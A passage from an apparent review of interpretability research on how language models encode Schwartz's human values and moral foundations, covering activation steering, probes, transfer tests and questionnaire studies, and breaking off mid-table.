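If a direction for security merely promoted English words like "safe", it should have little effect on a model answering in Korean. Han and colleagues therefore added the directions from English answers to the model's activations while it completed translations of Schwartz's questionnaire. The table shows the average increase in the steered value's score across the ten values, on the 6-point scale, for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns show the effect of each direction after the researchers removed its overlap with the other.

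| Language | Intrinsic | Prompted | Intrinsic without overlap | Prompted without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.86 | +2.44 | +0.23 | +1.31 |
| Chinese | +1.37 | +1.49 | +0.56 | +0.99 |
| Spanish | +2.13 | +2.71 | +0.87 | +1.96 |
| French | +2.05 | +2.46 | +1.28 | +1.89 |
| Korean | +1.29 | +1.95 | −0.58 | +1.96 |

Both full directions had large effects in every language. The gains were smaller, averaging about one point, when the model answered in its own words and another model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table probably overstates the effects somewhat, because the researchers chose the layer for each value by its effect on the questionnaire. The smallest model did much worse. Its intrinsic directions, at the strength that raised English scores by 0.80 points, slightly lowered scores in Chinese, Spanish and French, and lowered Korean scores by 1.61 points.

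The results for the larger model rule out an effect limited to English, but vocabulary could still explain part of them. To see which words a direction promotes, the researchers calculated how it would change the probabilities of the model's next word. The prompted directions mostly promoted names for the value, such as "safety" and "security". After the researchers removed the overlap, about a fifth of the most strongly promoted items were not English, including several Chinese words for safety. A model that has learned to translate "security" could therefore show part of the cross-language effect without otherwise understanding the value. The intrinsic directions promoted a wider range of words, such as "health", "support" and "management" for security, so this explanation fits them less well.

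In the last column, the prompted directions kept most of their effect after the part that overlaps with the intrinsic directions was removed. The circular arrangement, however, appeared only in what the two kinds of direction share. A direction can apparently have a strong effect on a model's answers while containing little of the circle, though the comparison is inexact because the vector left after removing the overlap differs slightly from the difference axis.

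Another check compared the intrinsic directions for benevolence and power with directions for altruism and forgiveness that other researchers had extracted for a different purpose. The cosine similarities with altruism and forgiveness were 0.31 and 0.37 for benevolence, and 0.03 and −0.21 for power. In a set of text-based games that score players for seeking power, adding the power directions raised the score by 7% to 11%, and adding the benevolence directions lowered it by about 3%. The directions for these two values are therefore somewhat related to the values they are named after, even outside Schwartz's questionnaire. However, power and benevolence are among the easiest values to tell apart, and the check did not cover the other eight.

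### Security next to self-direction

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found neighbouring values in the right places but not all of the opposites. Their method, ConVA, was meant to control the values that a model expresses, so they needed directions free of irrelevant topics.

Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for texts that do and do not express the value of security. Words like "digital" and "financial" were common in the first group and rare in the second, and the lists of the 25 most frequent words in each group had only 3 words in common. A direction computed from these texts might mostly represent a topic such as online banking instead of the value. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write a counterpart for each text that kept the setting and sentence structure but had the characters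 act on the opposite value. The new lists had 17 words in common, and most of the remaining differences concerned the value itself, such as "safe" in one group and "unpredictability" in the other. For each value, the researchers then trained a linear probe on the two groups and used its weights as the value direction.

Jin and colleagues compared the ten directions at the fifteenth layer of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. Values in the same higher-order group had similar directions. The five values that Schwartz associates with growth, those of openness to change and self-transcendence, also had similar directions, but to a lesser extent. But some opposed values had similar directions too, including security and self-direction, which are exactly opposite each other on the circle of ten. The researchers concluded that the model has some understanding of how human values are related but does not replicate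 the human system.

### Why a missing opposition counts for more

Two value directions can be similar for many reasons. The texts for both values may share topics, vocabulary, labels or a tone of approval, and a simple hierarchy of concepts would also put benevolence near universalism. Almost any account of the model would therefore predict similarity within groups of related values, but far fewer processes would reproduce the conflicts between values in Schwartz's theory.

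By Bayes' rule, finding similar directions for neighbouring values should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, but failing to find clearly different directions for opposing values can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directions for security and self-direction differ clearly in 80% of models that represent Schwartz's relations and in 20% of models that represent only which value words are related in subject. An undecided person who learns that the two directions are similar should lower their probability that the model represents Schwartz's relations from 50% to 20%.

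This reasoning assumes that the method could have detected an opposition. Jin and colleagues compared their ten directions without centring them (subtracting their average), so anything the directions had in common made every pair look more alike. In the earlier example of stimulation and security, centring turned a similarity of 0.80 into −0.66. A centred table would count against the circle if security were still closer to self-direction than to achievement or benevolence, which are nearer to security on the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues centred their vectors, which is one reason their results look more favourable to Schwartz.

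The texts for ConVA should have made an opposition easy to find, though. "Freely" was one of the words that marked the counterparts to the security texts, and one would expect the same word in texts that express self-direction. If the directions for security and self-direction had mainly reflected this contrast, they would have pointed away from each other. Something else that the two sets of texts shared must have outweighed it, possibly approval. GPT-4o may tend to illustrate values with admirable people, such as a careful planner for security and an independent thinker for self-direction. If the counterparts are reckless in one case and submissive in the other, both directions would partly run from bad to good. Nobody has tested this explanation for ConVA, but researchers studying a different theory of morality have run into the same difficulty.

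### Moral foundations in place of a circle

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, holds that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The theory predicts two clusters rather than a circle like Schwartz's. One contains care and fairness, which protect individuals, and the other contains loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Researchers can therefore ask, as with Schwartz's values, whether a model's directions have the arrangement that psychologists describe.

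Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They computed a direction for each of the five original moral foundations from about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. For contrast, they used scenes in which somebody merely breaks a social convention.

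The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher along its direction than non-moral posts did, so training on text alone is enough to produce these directions. Further training had different effects in different model families. For example, it strengthened the separation between care posts and non-moral posts in the smaller Llama model, but weakened the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

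The directions agree with human labels more often than chance, but only modestly. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scored higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures overstate the agreement because, for each model and foundation, the researchers used the layer with the largest separation among those where the direction had the right sign. In the smaller Llama base model, directions had the wrong sign in a third of the layers on average.

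The foundations did not fall into the two predicted groups. Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care in twelve of the fourteen models, and sanctity far from the other foundations in twelve. Only loyalty and authority were close together in every model, as the theory predicts. But the theory's grouping is less stable among people than Schwartz's circle. The relations between moral foundations vary considerably across cultures, so a model that departs from the grouping may still resemble some human populations.

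Yu and colleagues also linked moral foundations to Schwartz's values by steering models along a direction from authority towards care and giving them a 21-item version of his questionnaire. They expected universalism, benevolence and the self-transcendence group to rise, and tradition, conformity and the conservation group to fall. Across fourteen models, 76% of these changes had the expected sign. The six outcomes are not independent, because each group score is an average that includes the separate values, and centring the answers forces some scores to fall when others rise. In one base model, Mistral-7B, all six scores moved the wrong way. The experiment provides little evidence about Schwartz's circle, where self-transcendence and conservation are neighbours.

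### What the moral directions have in common

If the directions for all the moral foundations partly point the same way, the model may represent something common to all of morality, or the researcher's texts may share something that is not moral. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained linear probes for six foundations in three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. To control for non-moral similarities, it trained each probe on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. No published study of Schwartz's circle has used a comparable control.

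The six moral directions in the smallest model had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same procedure to six concepts with no special connection to morality: sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, although the probes for these concepts worked perfectly. But the average rose to 0.53, about twice that of the moral directions, when the non-moral texts were all contrasted with the same 40 neutral sentences. A careless choice of neutral texts can therefore produce a larger common component than morality does.

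Training checkpoints provided a second control. Before training, the average similarity of the moral directions was 0.06 and the probes performed at chance. The similarity rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 training steps, then declined slowly to 0.29. The sentences alone do not produce the common component, so the model must have learned something about them.

It is less clear that what the model learned is specific to morality. Tense and formality have little to do with each other, so we wouldn't expect their directions to be similar. The six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, so their directions could be similar just because the concepts are related, as directions for six sports would be. A stricter comparison would use six related non-moral concepts.

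The predicted grouping did not appear here either, but the test was weak. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10. The predicted split never ranked better than fourth. The pair most consistently close together in this study was care and sanctity, which Yu and colleagues mostly found far apart. This disagreement is a reason not to read much into the exact position of any one concept.

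### Good versus bad

Both studies leave open whether their directions track morality or a more general feeling that something is good or bad. Mocking a student and betraying a friend are unpleasant to read about, but so are a burnt dinner and a week of rain, which are not moral matters. Sentiment was one of Reblitz-Richardson's six non-moral concepts, but a single sentiment direction cannot show whether feeling is what the moral directions share. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a set of pleasant and unpleasant non-moral texts with neutral counterparts.

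Yu and colleagues checked their scenes with VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of a text from −1 to 1, largely from its words. Scenes about authority averaged −0.19, scenes about loyalty +0.21, and non-moral scenes +0.01, so the moral scenes were not uniformly more negative in tone. But VADER can easily miss what makes a scene bad. In the scene at the school play, for example, the cheerful word "laughing" describes cruelty. The check rules out a simple difference in emotional vocabulary, but the scenes still differ in how readers would judge the events.

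This confound could also affect Schwartz's circle. People consider all ten values important, and centring should remove that shared approval, but people still approve of some values more than others. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the median group rated caring for others far above its average and dominance far below it. A scale from good to bad would therefore separate benevolence from power, which is one of the circle's two main oppositions.

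Suppose that, after centring, benevolence has the direction (2, 1) and power has (−2, 1), where the first number represents general approval. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, which looks like the conflict between these values in Schwartz's theory. If we set the first number to zero, both directions become (0, 1) and their similarity is 1, so the opposition came entirely from approval.

The other main opposition could have an equally simple source, since texts about stimulation tend to be exciting and texts about security and tradition tend to be calm. A model that tracked only how pleasant and how exciting a text is might place the four higher-order groups in roughly the right order, just as Korchinski and colleagues' two independent contrasts would. Researchers could test this with the texts that Reblitz-Richardson proposes, together with exciting and calm texts about neutral subjects. They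 would compute a direction for each contrast, remove both from every value direction, and check whether the values still form a circle, with the same order within each group.

### From readable structure to the four claims

These studies give good evidence that models encode individual values and moral concerns. Directions computed from one set of texts separate new texts better than chance, and the moral directions are absent before training. The evidence is weaker for relations between values, because these depend heavily on the researcher's choices. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the moral directions in a larger model from 30 scenes that other researchers had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original texts averaged about 0.41. Estimates from five scenes per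 foundation are noisy, but the choice of texts apparently affected the directions more than the choice of foundation did. The method of calculation also affected them. Directions for the same foundation had a similarity of about 0.7 between probes and simple averages, and different foundations had more similar directions when averages were used.

Researchers can find structure in a model that the model does not use. Han and colleagues trained probes that identified value expression almost perfectly, yet adding the probes' directions raised questionnaire scores in Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for directions from simple averages. The best direction for recognising a value was therefore not the best one for changing the model's answers. The steering results show that the model's outputs depend on something close to the value directions, but do not establish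 that they depend on how those directions are arranged, because the researchers measured the effect only on the value they steered, not on its neighbours and opposites.

To understand values, a model would have to apply them correctly when they conflict. Reblitz-Richardson came closest to testing this by computing directions for 300 dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of pain. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. So the model represents a dilemma partly in terms of the relevant values. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but acknowledges that the dilemmas read like stories and the single-foundation sentences do not. The probes only had to distinguish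 dilemmas from neutral text, which they could do even if the model did not know whether the patient's consent should matter.

None of the directions is evidence that the model endorses a value, although the name "intrinsic expression" may suggest otherwise. A model that explains how to get a raise expresses achievement because the user asked about money. Its activations could yield the same direction even if achievement doesn't influence what the model does when nobody has asked for career advice.

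## Experiments that intervene on value directions

A direction in a model's activations can indicate which value a text expresses without affecting what the model writes. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations along that direction and leaving everything else alone. If they do this with the direction for security, any systematic change in the model's answers must come from the intervention. Adding a direction shows whether it is enough to change the output, and removing it shows whether the model normally depends on it.

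A large push in any direction might disturb a model, so researchers should also try pushes of the same size in random directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. The median statistically significant side effect of the real steering directions was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

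Schwartz's theory is about how values relate to each other, so showing that steering works for one value, such as security, is not enough to test it. The theory predicts, for example, that steering a model towards stimulation will also strengthen hedonism and weaken conformity. Abootorabi and colleagues ran a test of this kind across 20 values in September 2026.

### Seven ways to steer

The researchers drew 200 pairs of answers for each value from their collection of about 26,000 and compared seven steering methods. Four start from the model's activations. The simplest averages the difference between activations for value-laden and neutral answers. The sparse-feature method does much the same, but first uses a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. This method also discards features that both kinds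 of answer share. Of the other two methods, one rotates the activation towards the average difference, and the other moves it in small steps towards the region that a classifier associates with the value.

The remaining three methods start from the model's behaviour. They either adjust a vector until the model becomes more likely to give the value-laden answer, or estimate how the activations would shift if the model were trained for one step towards that answer. Any vector that changes the answers counts as a success, whether or not it resembles the model's own representation of the value.

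To compare the methods, Abootorabi and colleagues calculated the average change each makes to the activations. They then centred the resulting 20 vectors and rank-correlated the similarities between them with those between evenly spaced points on a circle. The table shows these correlations for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The gain is how many percentage points more often the base model picks the value-laden answer from two options.

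| Method | Circle, Qwen base | Circle, Qwen tuned | Gain, Qwen base | Circle, Llama base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
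| Direct optimisation | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| One training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

All four activation-based methods match the circle better than the raw activations do. None of the correlations for the optimised methods differs significantly from zero, even by a test that is too lenient because it treats the 190 pairs of values as independent.

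A correlation of 0.51 means that position on the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. *Value Faces* (2026) reports that correlations between the values people expressed in conversations fell from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones, and that their rank correlation with distance on the circle was −0.54. The match in Qwen is about as close as in these human data, although the two studies measured very different things.

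Abootorabi and colleagues also tried the methods on six moral foundations, which the theory divides into a family of two and a family of four. For the activation-based methods, directions within a family were more similar than directions across families, by 0.04 to 0.10. For the optimised methods, the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03. These results support the theory only weakly, because there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a pair and a group of four, so the predicted grouping would come out best by chance one time in 15.

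### How stable the match is

The ranking of the activation-based methods is not reliable, because their scores changed in the robustness checks. The sparse-feature method's 0.51 for Qwen is the highest of the main results, but it fell in every check, to 0.45 with new examples, 0.44 with paraphrased questions and answers, and 0.31 in the set that favoured arguments with a single label. That last score was slightly below those of simple averaging and rotation. The small-steps method rose from 0.27 to 0.43 with paraphrased texts, and in Llama both simple averaging and rotation rose to 0.53 with new examples.

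The gap between the two families is much more stable. In all three checks and both models, the optimised methods stayed between −0.09 and 0.10, while the activation-based methods never fell below 0.21. All seven methods used the same texts, labels and centring, so these alone do not force a circle to appear. Label overlap could still explain the circle, because it affects averages directly and may not affect an optimised vector in the same way.

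The neutral answers may be another weakness. Abootorabi and colleagues checked 100 of the generated examples by hand and judged 89% of the neutral answers valid. Most of the others either expressed the value or contrasted too little with the human answer. The neutral answers also tend to be objections, because the instructions for writing them included questioning a proposal's cost or citing a case where it had failed, while the value-laden answers argue for the proposal. Each vector may therefore partly represent support for proposals in general. Centring should remove most of this, because all 20 vectors share it.

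### Larger models and instruction tuning

The match with the circle improves with model size. With simple averaging, the correlation in the Qwen3.5 family rises from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34 at 2 billion, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 9 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rises from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. For the raw activations in Qwen3.5, the correlation stays between 0.16 and 0.22, with no steady trend.

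This trend is some of the better evidence that the circle reflects something the models have learned. Every model processed texts with the same labels, so label overlap does not easily explain why larger models match the circle better. Across model families, however, neither size nor general ability predicts the match well. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The exact figures also need caution, because *Steering Geometry* reports two scores for simple averaging in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods. That difference is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring model sizes.

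Instruction tuning weakened the circle in Qwen3.5-9B. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse features and from 0.46 to 0.24 for simple averages. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that training after the base stage erodes a model's representation of values. If so, training meant to make a model behave well can weaken the circle, which would be surprising if good behaviour depended on it. Tuning may instead add new differences between the two kinds of answer, such as how helpful they sound, which obscure a structure that is still there.

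The result comes from a single pair of models, and related evidence suggests that other families may differ. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly models' answers to a moral questionnaire responded to steering along moral directions. In four pairs of Qwen models, the base version responded about two to four times as strongly as the instruction-tuned version. But tuning raised the response from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. These figures don't contradict the finding about the circle, because they measure the effect of individual directions and not how the directions are arranged. They do show that some instruction-tuning procedures strengthen a model's response to moral directions while others weaken it.

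### Steering one value and measuring the rest

In the transfer test, Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value, gave it test questions about each of the other 19, and recorded how much more often it picked the value-laden answer than it did without steering. They repeated this for every value, producing a 20-by-20 table with 380 entries off the diagonal.

These raw changes mostly reflect differences between vectors and between values, rather than relations between values. Some vectors raise scores for nearly every value, and some values are easy to raise with nearly any vector. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of each row and each column. Suppose steering towards stimulation raises hedonism by 9 points and tradition by 3, its average effect is 6, and both values are equally easy to raise. The adjusted entries are then +3 and −3. The theory predicts this difference,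 even though the stimulation vector made both values more likely.

The main score weights each adjusted entry by the similarity that the circle predicts:

transfer score = (1/380) × Σ T(a, b) × cos(18° × k),

where T(a, b) is the adjusted effect of steering value a on value b, and k is the number of steps between them. The score is high if steering helps neighbouring values and suppresses opposite ones. A second score ignores the size of the effects. It averages them at each distance from 1 to 10 and measures how consistently the averages fall as the distance grows, with 1 for a perfect decline.

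Both scores separated the two families of methods. On the second score, the activation-based methods got 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The optimised methods got 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative scores in Llama, where they tended to help distant values more than near ones. So vectors that match the circle tend to have side effects that match it too.

Abootorabi and colleagues argue that a method's match with the circle predicts transfer better than its success on the steered value does. Across seven methods and two models, the main transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match and 0.78 with the gain on the steered value. With only 14 results, this difference is far too small to be informative. Much of the 0.84 could also come from the difference between activation-based and optimised methods. If the eight activation-based results all ranked above the six optimised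 ones on both match and transfer, in random order within each family, the expected correlation would be 0.74.

The test questions are also a weak point. Only a tenth of the 200 examples for each value are reserved for testing, so there are about 20 questions per value and one changed answer moves an entry by 5 points. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but it doesn't fix the problem of shared labels. An argument labelled with both personal and societal security could help create one vector and then appear in the test for the other. The researchers repeated their analysis of the geometry with fewer such arguments, but they did not repeat the transfer test.

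### How much of the transfer follows from the geometry

Similar vectors should have similar effects, so part of the transfer result may follow from the match with the circle. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the directions for stimulation, hedonism and security were (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Suppose the model becomes more likely to pick the secure option as its activation moves along (−2, 1). Adding the stimulation direction then changes this preference by 3 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −6, and adding the hedonism direction changes it by −3. This pattern can arise without the model comparing stimulation with security.

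The argument also covers the adjusted table. Let v(a) be the vector for value a, and g(b) the direction in which the model's preference for answers expressing value b rises fastest. For a small push, the effect of a on b is proportional to the product v(a) · g(b). Subtracting the row and column averages (and adding back the overall average) turns this into

[v(a) − average v] · [g(b) − average g].

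If g(b) points the same way as v(b) for every value, these are the same products of centred vectors that the researchers used to calculate the match with the circle. The transfer test would then measure the same geometry again.

In practice, g(b) and v(b) can differ considerably, because v(b) reflects how two sets of texts differ at one layer, while g(b) depends on what all the later layers do. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is also symmetric, but side effects often are not. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

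Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by modelling how steering at one layer changes the activations four or five layers later. They estimated these changes using only text that the models had produced without steering, then checked which behaviours a set of probes detected at the later layer. For the strongest side effects it predicted, the method was right about the direction of the effect in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

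Values show similar asymmetries. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) gave models targets for two of Schwartz's values at once and found that opposed values traded off, often unequally. For instance, conformity tended to dominate hedonism. Schwartz's value circle predicts that these two values conflict, but not which one will dominate.

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, show how much the geometry of value vectors can differ from the vectors' effects. They steered three models towards 21 workplace values, such as privacy and innovation. When the vectors came from pairs of answers in which one followed all the relevant values and the other violated them, vectors for different values had average similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. The researchers then changed the pairs so that the instructions for the second answer left out only one value, and the average absolute similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.45.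 The models had not changed, so much of the original geometry came from the choice of texts.

The less similar vectors still did not control values independently. Mittal and colleagues found that in one model, steering changed the intended value, on average, 0.45 times as much as it changed the others. It made the other two models slightly worse at following the intended value. There were only 16 scenarios per value, and the two human annotators who checked some of the scoring often disagreed, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

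These studies make the transfer result more informative than the simple argument suggests. Similar vectors often fail to have similar effects, so a circular pattern of side effects is not guaranteed. But the pattern could still come from something that neighbouring values share in the texts, such as their topics. To find out how much the circle adds, researchers could predict all 380 entries from the similarities of the vectors and a forecast like that of Ong and colleagues, then check whether distance on the circle explains any of the remaining variation.

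### Steering without the circle

Direct optimisation raised the choice of value-laden answers in Qwen by 9.6 points, about as much as rotation did, although the arrangement of its vectors barely resembles the circle. A researcher can therefore control which value a model expresses without arranging the vectors in a circle. In Llama, the optimised methods were only about a third as effective as averaging, which makes the comparison less fair.

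The missing circle in the optimised vectors is harder to interpret than it seems. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that later layers ignore some changes to the activations. If the output depends only on the first of two numbers, then adding (3, 0) and adding (3, 5) have the same effect, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.51. In general, if a matrix J describes how small changes in the activations affect the output, and w is a change with Jw = 0, then

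J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv.

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of computing vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The two methods produced vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the differences between their effects were small or negligible. However, if two vectors with a similarity of −0.54 have the same effect, it may be because neither has much effect.

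Nothing in the optimisation prevents these ineffective components, and they could hide a circle. Suppose the effective part of each vector has length 1, the ineffective part has length 3, and the ineffective parts for different values are unrelated. The similarities between values then shrink to a tenth of their size, so a strong opposition of −0.8 becomes −0.08, which noise could easily obscure.

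The transfer test helps here because it measures changes in the model's answers, which ineffective components cannot influence. If the optimised vectors contained a hidden circle, their side effects should have followed it. They did so only faintly in Qwen and not at all in Llama, so the optimised vectors probably work in some other way. For example, they might make the model prefer answers that sound like the human-written ones, which would help with every value. Even then, the model may still use the circle when nobody is steering it.

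*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked for five broad personality traits in a model's activations and found that the directions of greatest variation did not work for steering. Maps of values also tend to show the directions along which the value vectors vary most, so such a map can be accurate even if its two axes have no effect on what the model writes.

### Moral judgement and the price of a watch

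Adding a vector shows what a model can be made to do, so experiments that remove something are a useful complement. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and from economic value. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and varied the number of grammatical errors. In another set, they varied the price of a background object, such as a nurse's $25 Casio or $7,500 Omega watch.

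Human ratings of the sentences' grammar were almost unrelated to ratings of their morality, but many models confused the two. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of one about paying for clean water at 9.29. Its ratings of the objects' economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at only 0.24 with the actual price. Larger commercial models kept grammar separate from morality, but morality still affected some of these models' estimates of economic value.

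Cho and colleagues then intervened on the direction that separates morally good actions from bad ones. If m is this direction, scaled to length 1, the usual way to remove it from an activation x is to compute x − (x · m)m. This did not work reliably, so they subtracted twice as much:

x′ = x − 2(x · m)m.

With m = (1, 0), ordinary removal turns the activation (3, 1) into (0, 1), while the stronger version turns it into (−3, 1). By using the stronger version, the researchers reversed the moral component instead of removing it.

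In Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At the most effective layer, it also raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of qualities unrelated to value, such as the size of animals, did not change. Two other models showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because its judgements got worse when morality was relevant to them and better when it wasn't. The remaining correlation of 0.68 suggests that the model also represents morality elsewhere, as Cho and colleagues suspect. That could explain why only the stronger intervention, reversing the direction, worked. If a model holds two equal copies of the same moral information, deleting one leaves half of its influence, while reversing one cancels the other. If there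 had been only one copy, reversing it would have left the price estimates just as biased, with expensive objects now appearing next to immoral acts.

The experiment tests only one direction, not the circle, but it makes one alternative explanation of the transfer results more plausible. Moral approval evidently influences models' judgements where it should be irrelevant. Steering towards benevolence might therefore raise universalism and lower power just because people approve of power less than the other two. Controlling for pleasant and unpleasant wording would not be enough to rule this out, since Cho and colleagues report that the emotional tone of their sentences did not explain the link between morality and price. Researchers would have to remove the moral direction from all 20 value vectors and repeat the transfer test.

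### Predicting side effects from a model's own answers

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned the relations between values from models' behaviour, without assuming that the values form a circle. They asked two small instruction-tuned models questions about 17 psychological dimensions. The models answered as each of 100 invented characters, and also with no character, while the researchers amplified one of 25 sparse features at a time. This produced 2,525 sets of scores.

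The researchers then used an algorithm that looks for causal relations by checking which correlations disappear when it holds other variables constant. If achievement and resilience are correlated, but not among cases with the same level of positive coping, the algorithm draws no direct link between them. It produces a graph in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

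For comparison, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory. They tested both graphs with 25 new characters and new questions. The table shows how often values changed when a graph predicted that they would and when it predicted that they would not.

| Model and method of steering | Learned graph: change predicted | Learned graph: no change predicted | GPT-4o's graph: change predicted | GPT-4o's graph: no change predicted |
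|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, characters | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2B, sparse features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, characters | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, sparse features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The learned graph did better in all four comparisons, although many values changed when it predicted they would not. The values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human ones.

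The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Schwartz's theory specifies which values are compatible and which conflict, but not which values cause others to change, so GPT-4o had to invent the arrows. Most of the 17 dimensions are not Schwartz's values. They include anxiety disorder, social cynicism, breadth of interest and the six types that Allport and Vernon listed in 1931. The scoring also counted any change in a value as a success, whether it rose or fell, which ignored the difference between compatible and opposing values that is central to Schwartz's circle. Finally, the learned graph had an advantage because it came from the same model it was tested on.

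The study is more convincing about how accurately the models can describe their own values. Kang and colleagues also asked each model to draw a graph of its own values, and these graphs predicted side effects no better than GPT-4o's did. A model can apparently give a reasonable account of how values are related while its own answers follow different relations.

### Telling use from by-product

None of these experiments changes the relations between values while leaving the individual values intact. Such an experiment would need a task for which the circle is useful. Predicting a person's values from a few facts about them is a good candidate. Given a text in which Anna quits a safe job to sail around the world, a model could use the circle to predict that she probably also values pleasure and cares less than others about conformity, although the text mentions neither.

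A researcher would find the plane in the model's activations where the values form a circle, then rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane while the model answers questions about Anna. With 20 values, each step is 18°, so a rotation of 36° should move Anna from stimulation to achievement. If the model uses the circle, the rest of her profile should shift too. Its answers should describe her as caring more about power, and the value she cares least about should also move two places. A rotation of 180° should make the model describe her as someone who avoids upsetting other people.

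If the circle is a by-product, the same rotation might make the answers less coherent or change a few of them, but it would not move the profile round the circle in order. Equal rotations in randomly chosen planes would show how much disruption to expect from the intervention alone. To separate knowledge of how values relate from knowledge of the values themselves, the researcher should also delete the plane and check whether the model gets worse at inferring Anna's other values but still recognises each value in a sentence.

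Interventions have already worked on simpler structures, such as the circles in the network that adds numbers and the record of the board in the model trained on Othello. For values, the test texts should come from people who don't know Schwartz's theory, and each should express a single value, so that a successful rotation could not be due to shared labels. Even then, success would show only that the model uses the circle to reason about Anna. To learn whether the circle also affects the model's own conduct, the researcher would have to repeat the rotation while the model makes its own choices.

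## Models' answers to value questionnaires

Anyone can give a chatbot a questionnaire, whereas steering experiments require access to the model's activations. Psychologists also have decades of human answers to compare with. But a questionnaire study needs respondents who differ from one another, so researchers testing a single model have to create those differences, usually by telling the model who to answer as. These instructions strongly affect whether the values form a circle.

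### One model, 300 sessions

Rozen and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered the PVQ-RR in 300 separate sessions for each of five prompts. The table shows how much the resulting maps differed from the human map across all six models and two temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are.

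| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Misfit to the human map |
|---|---|---|
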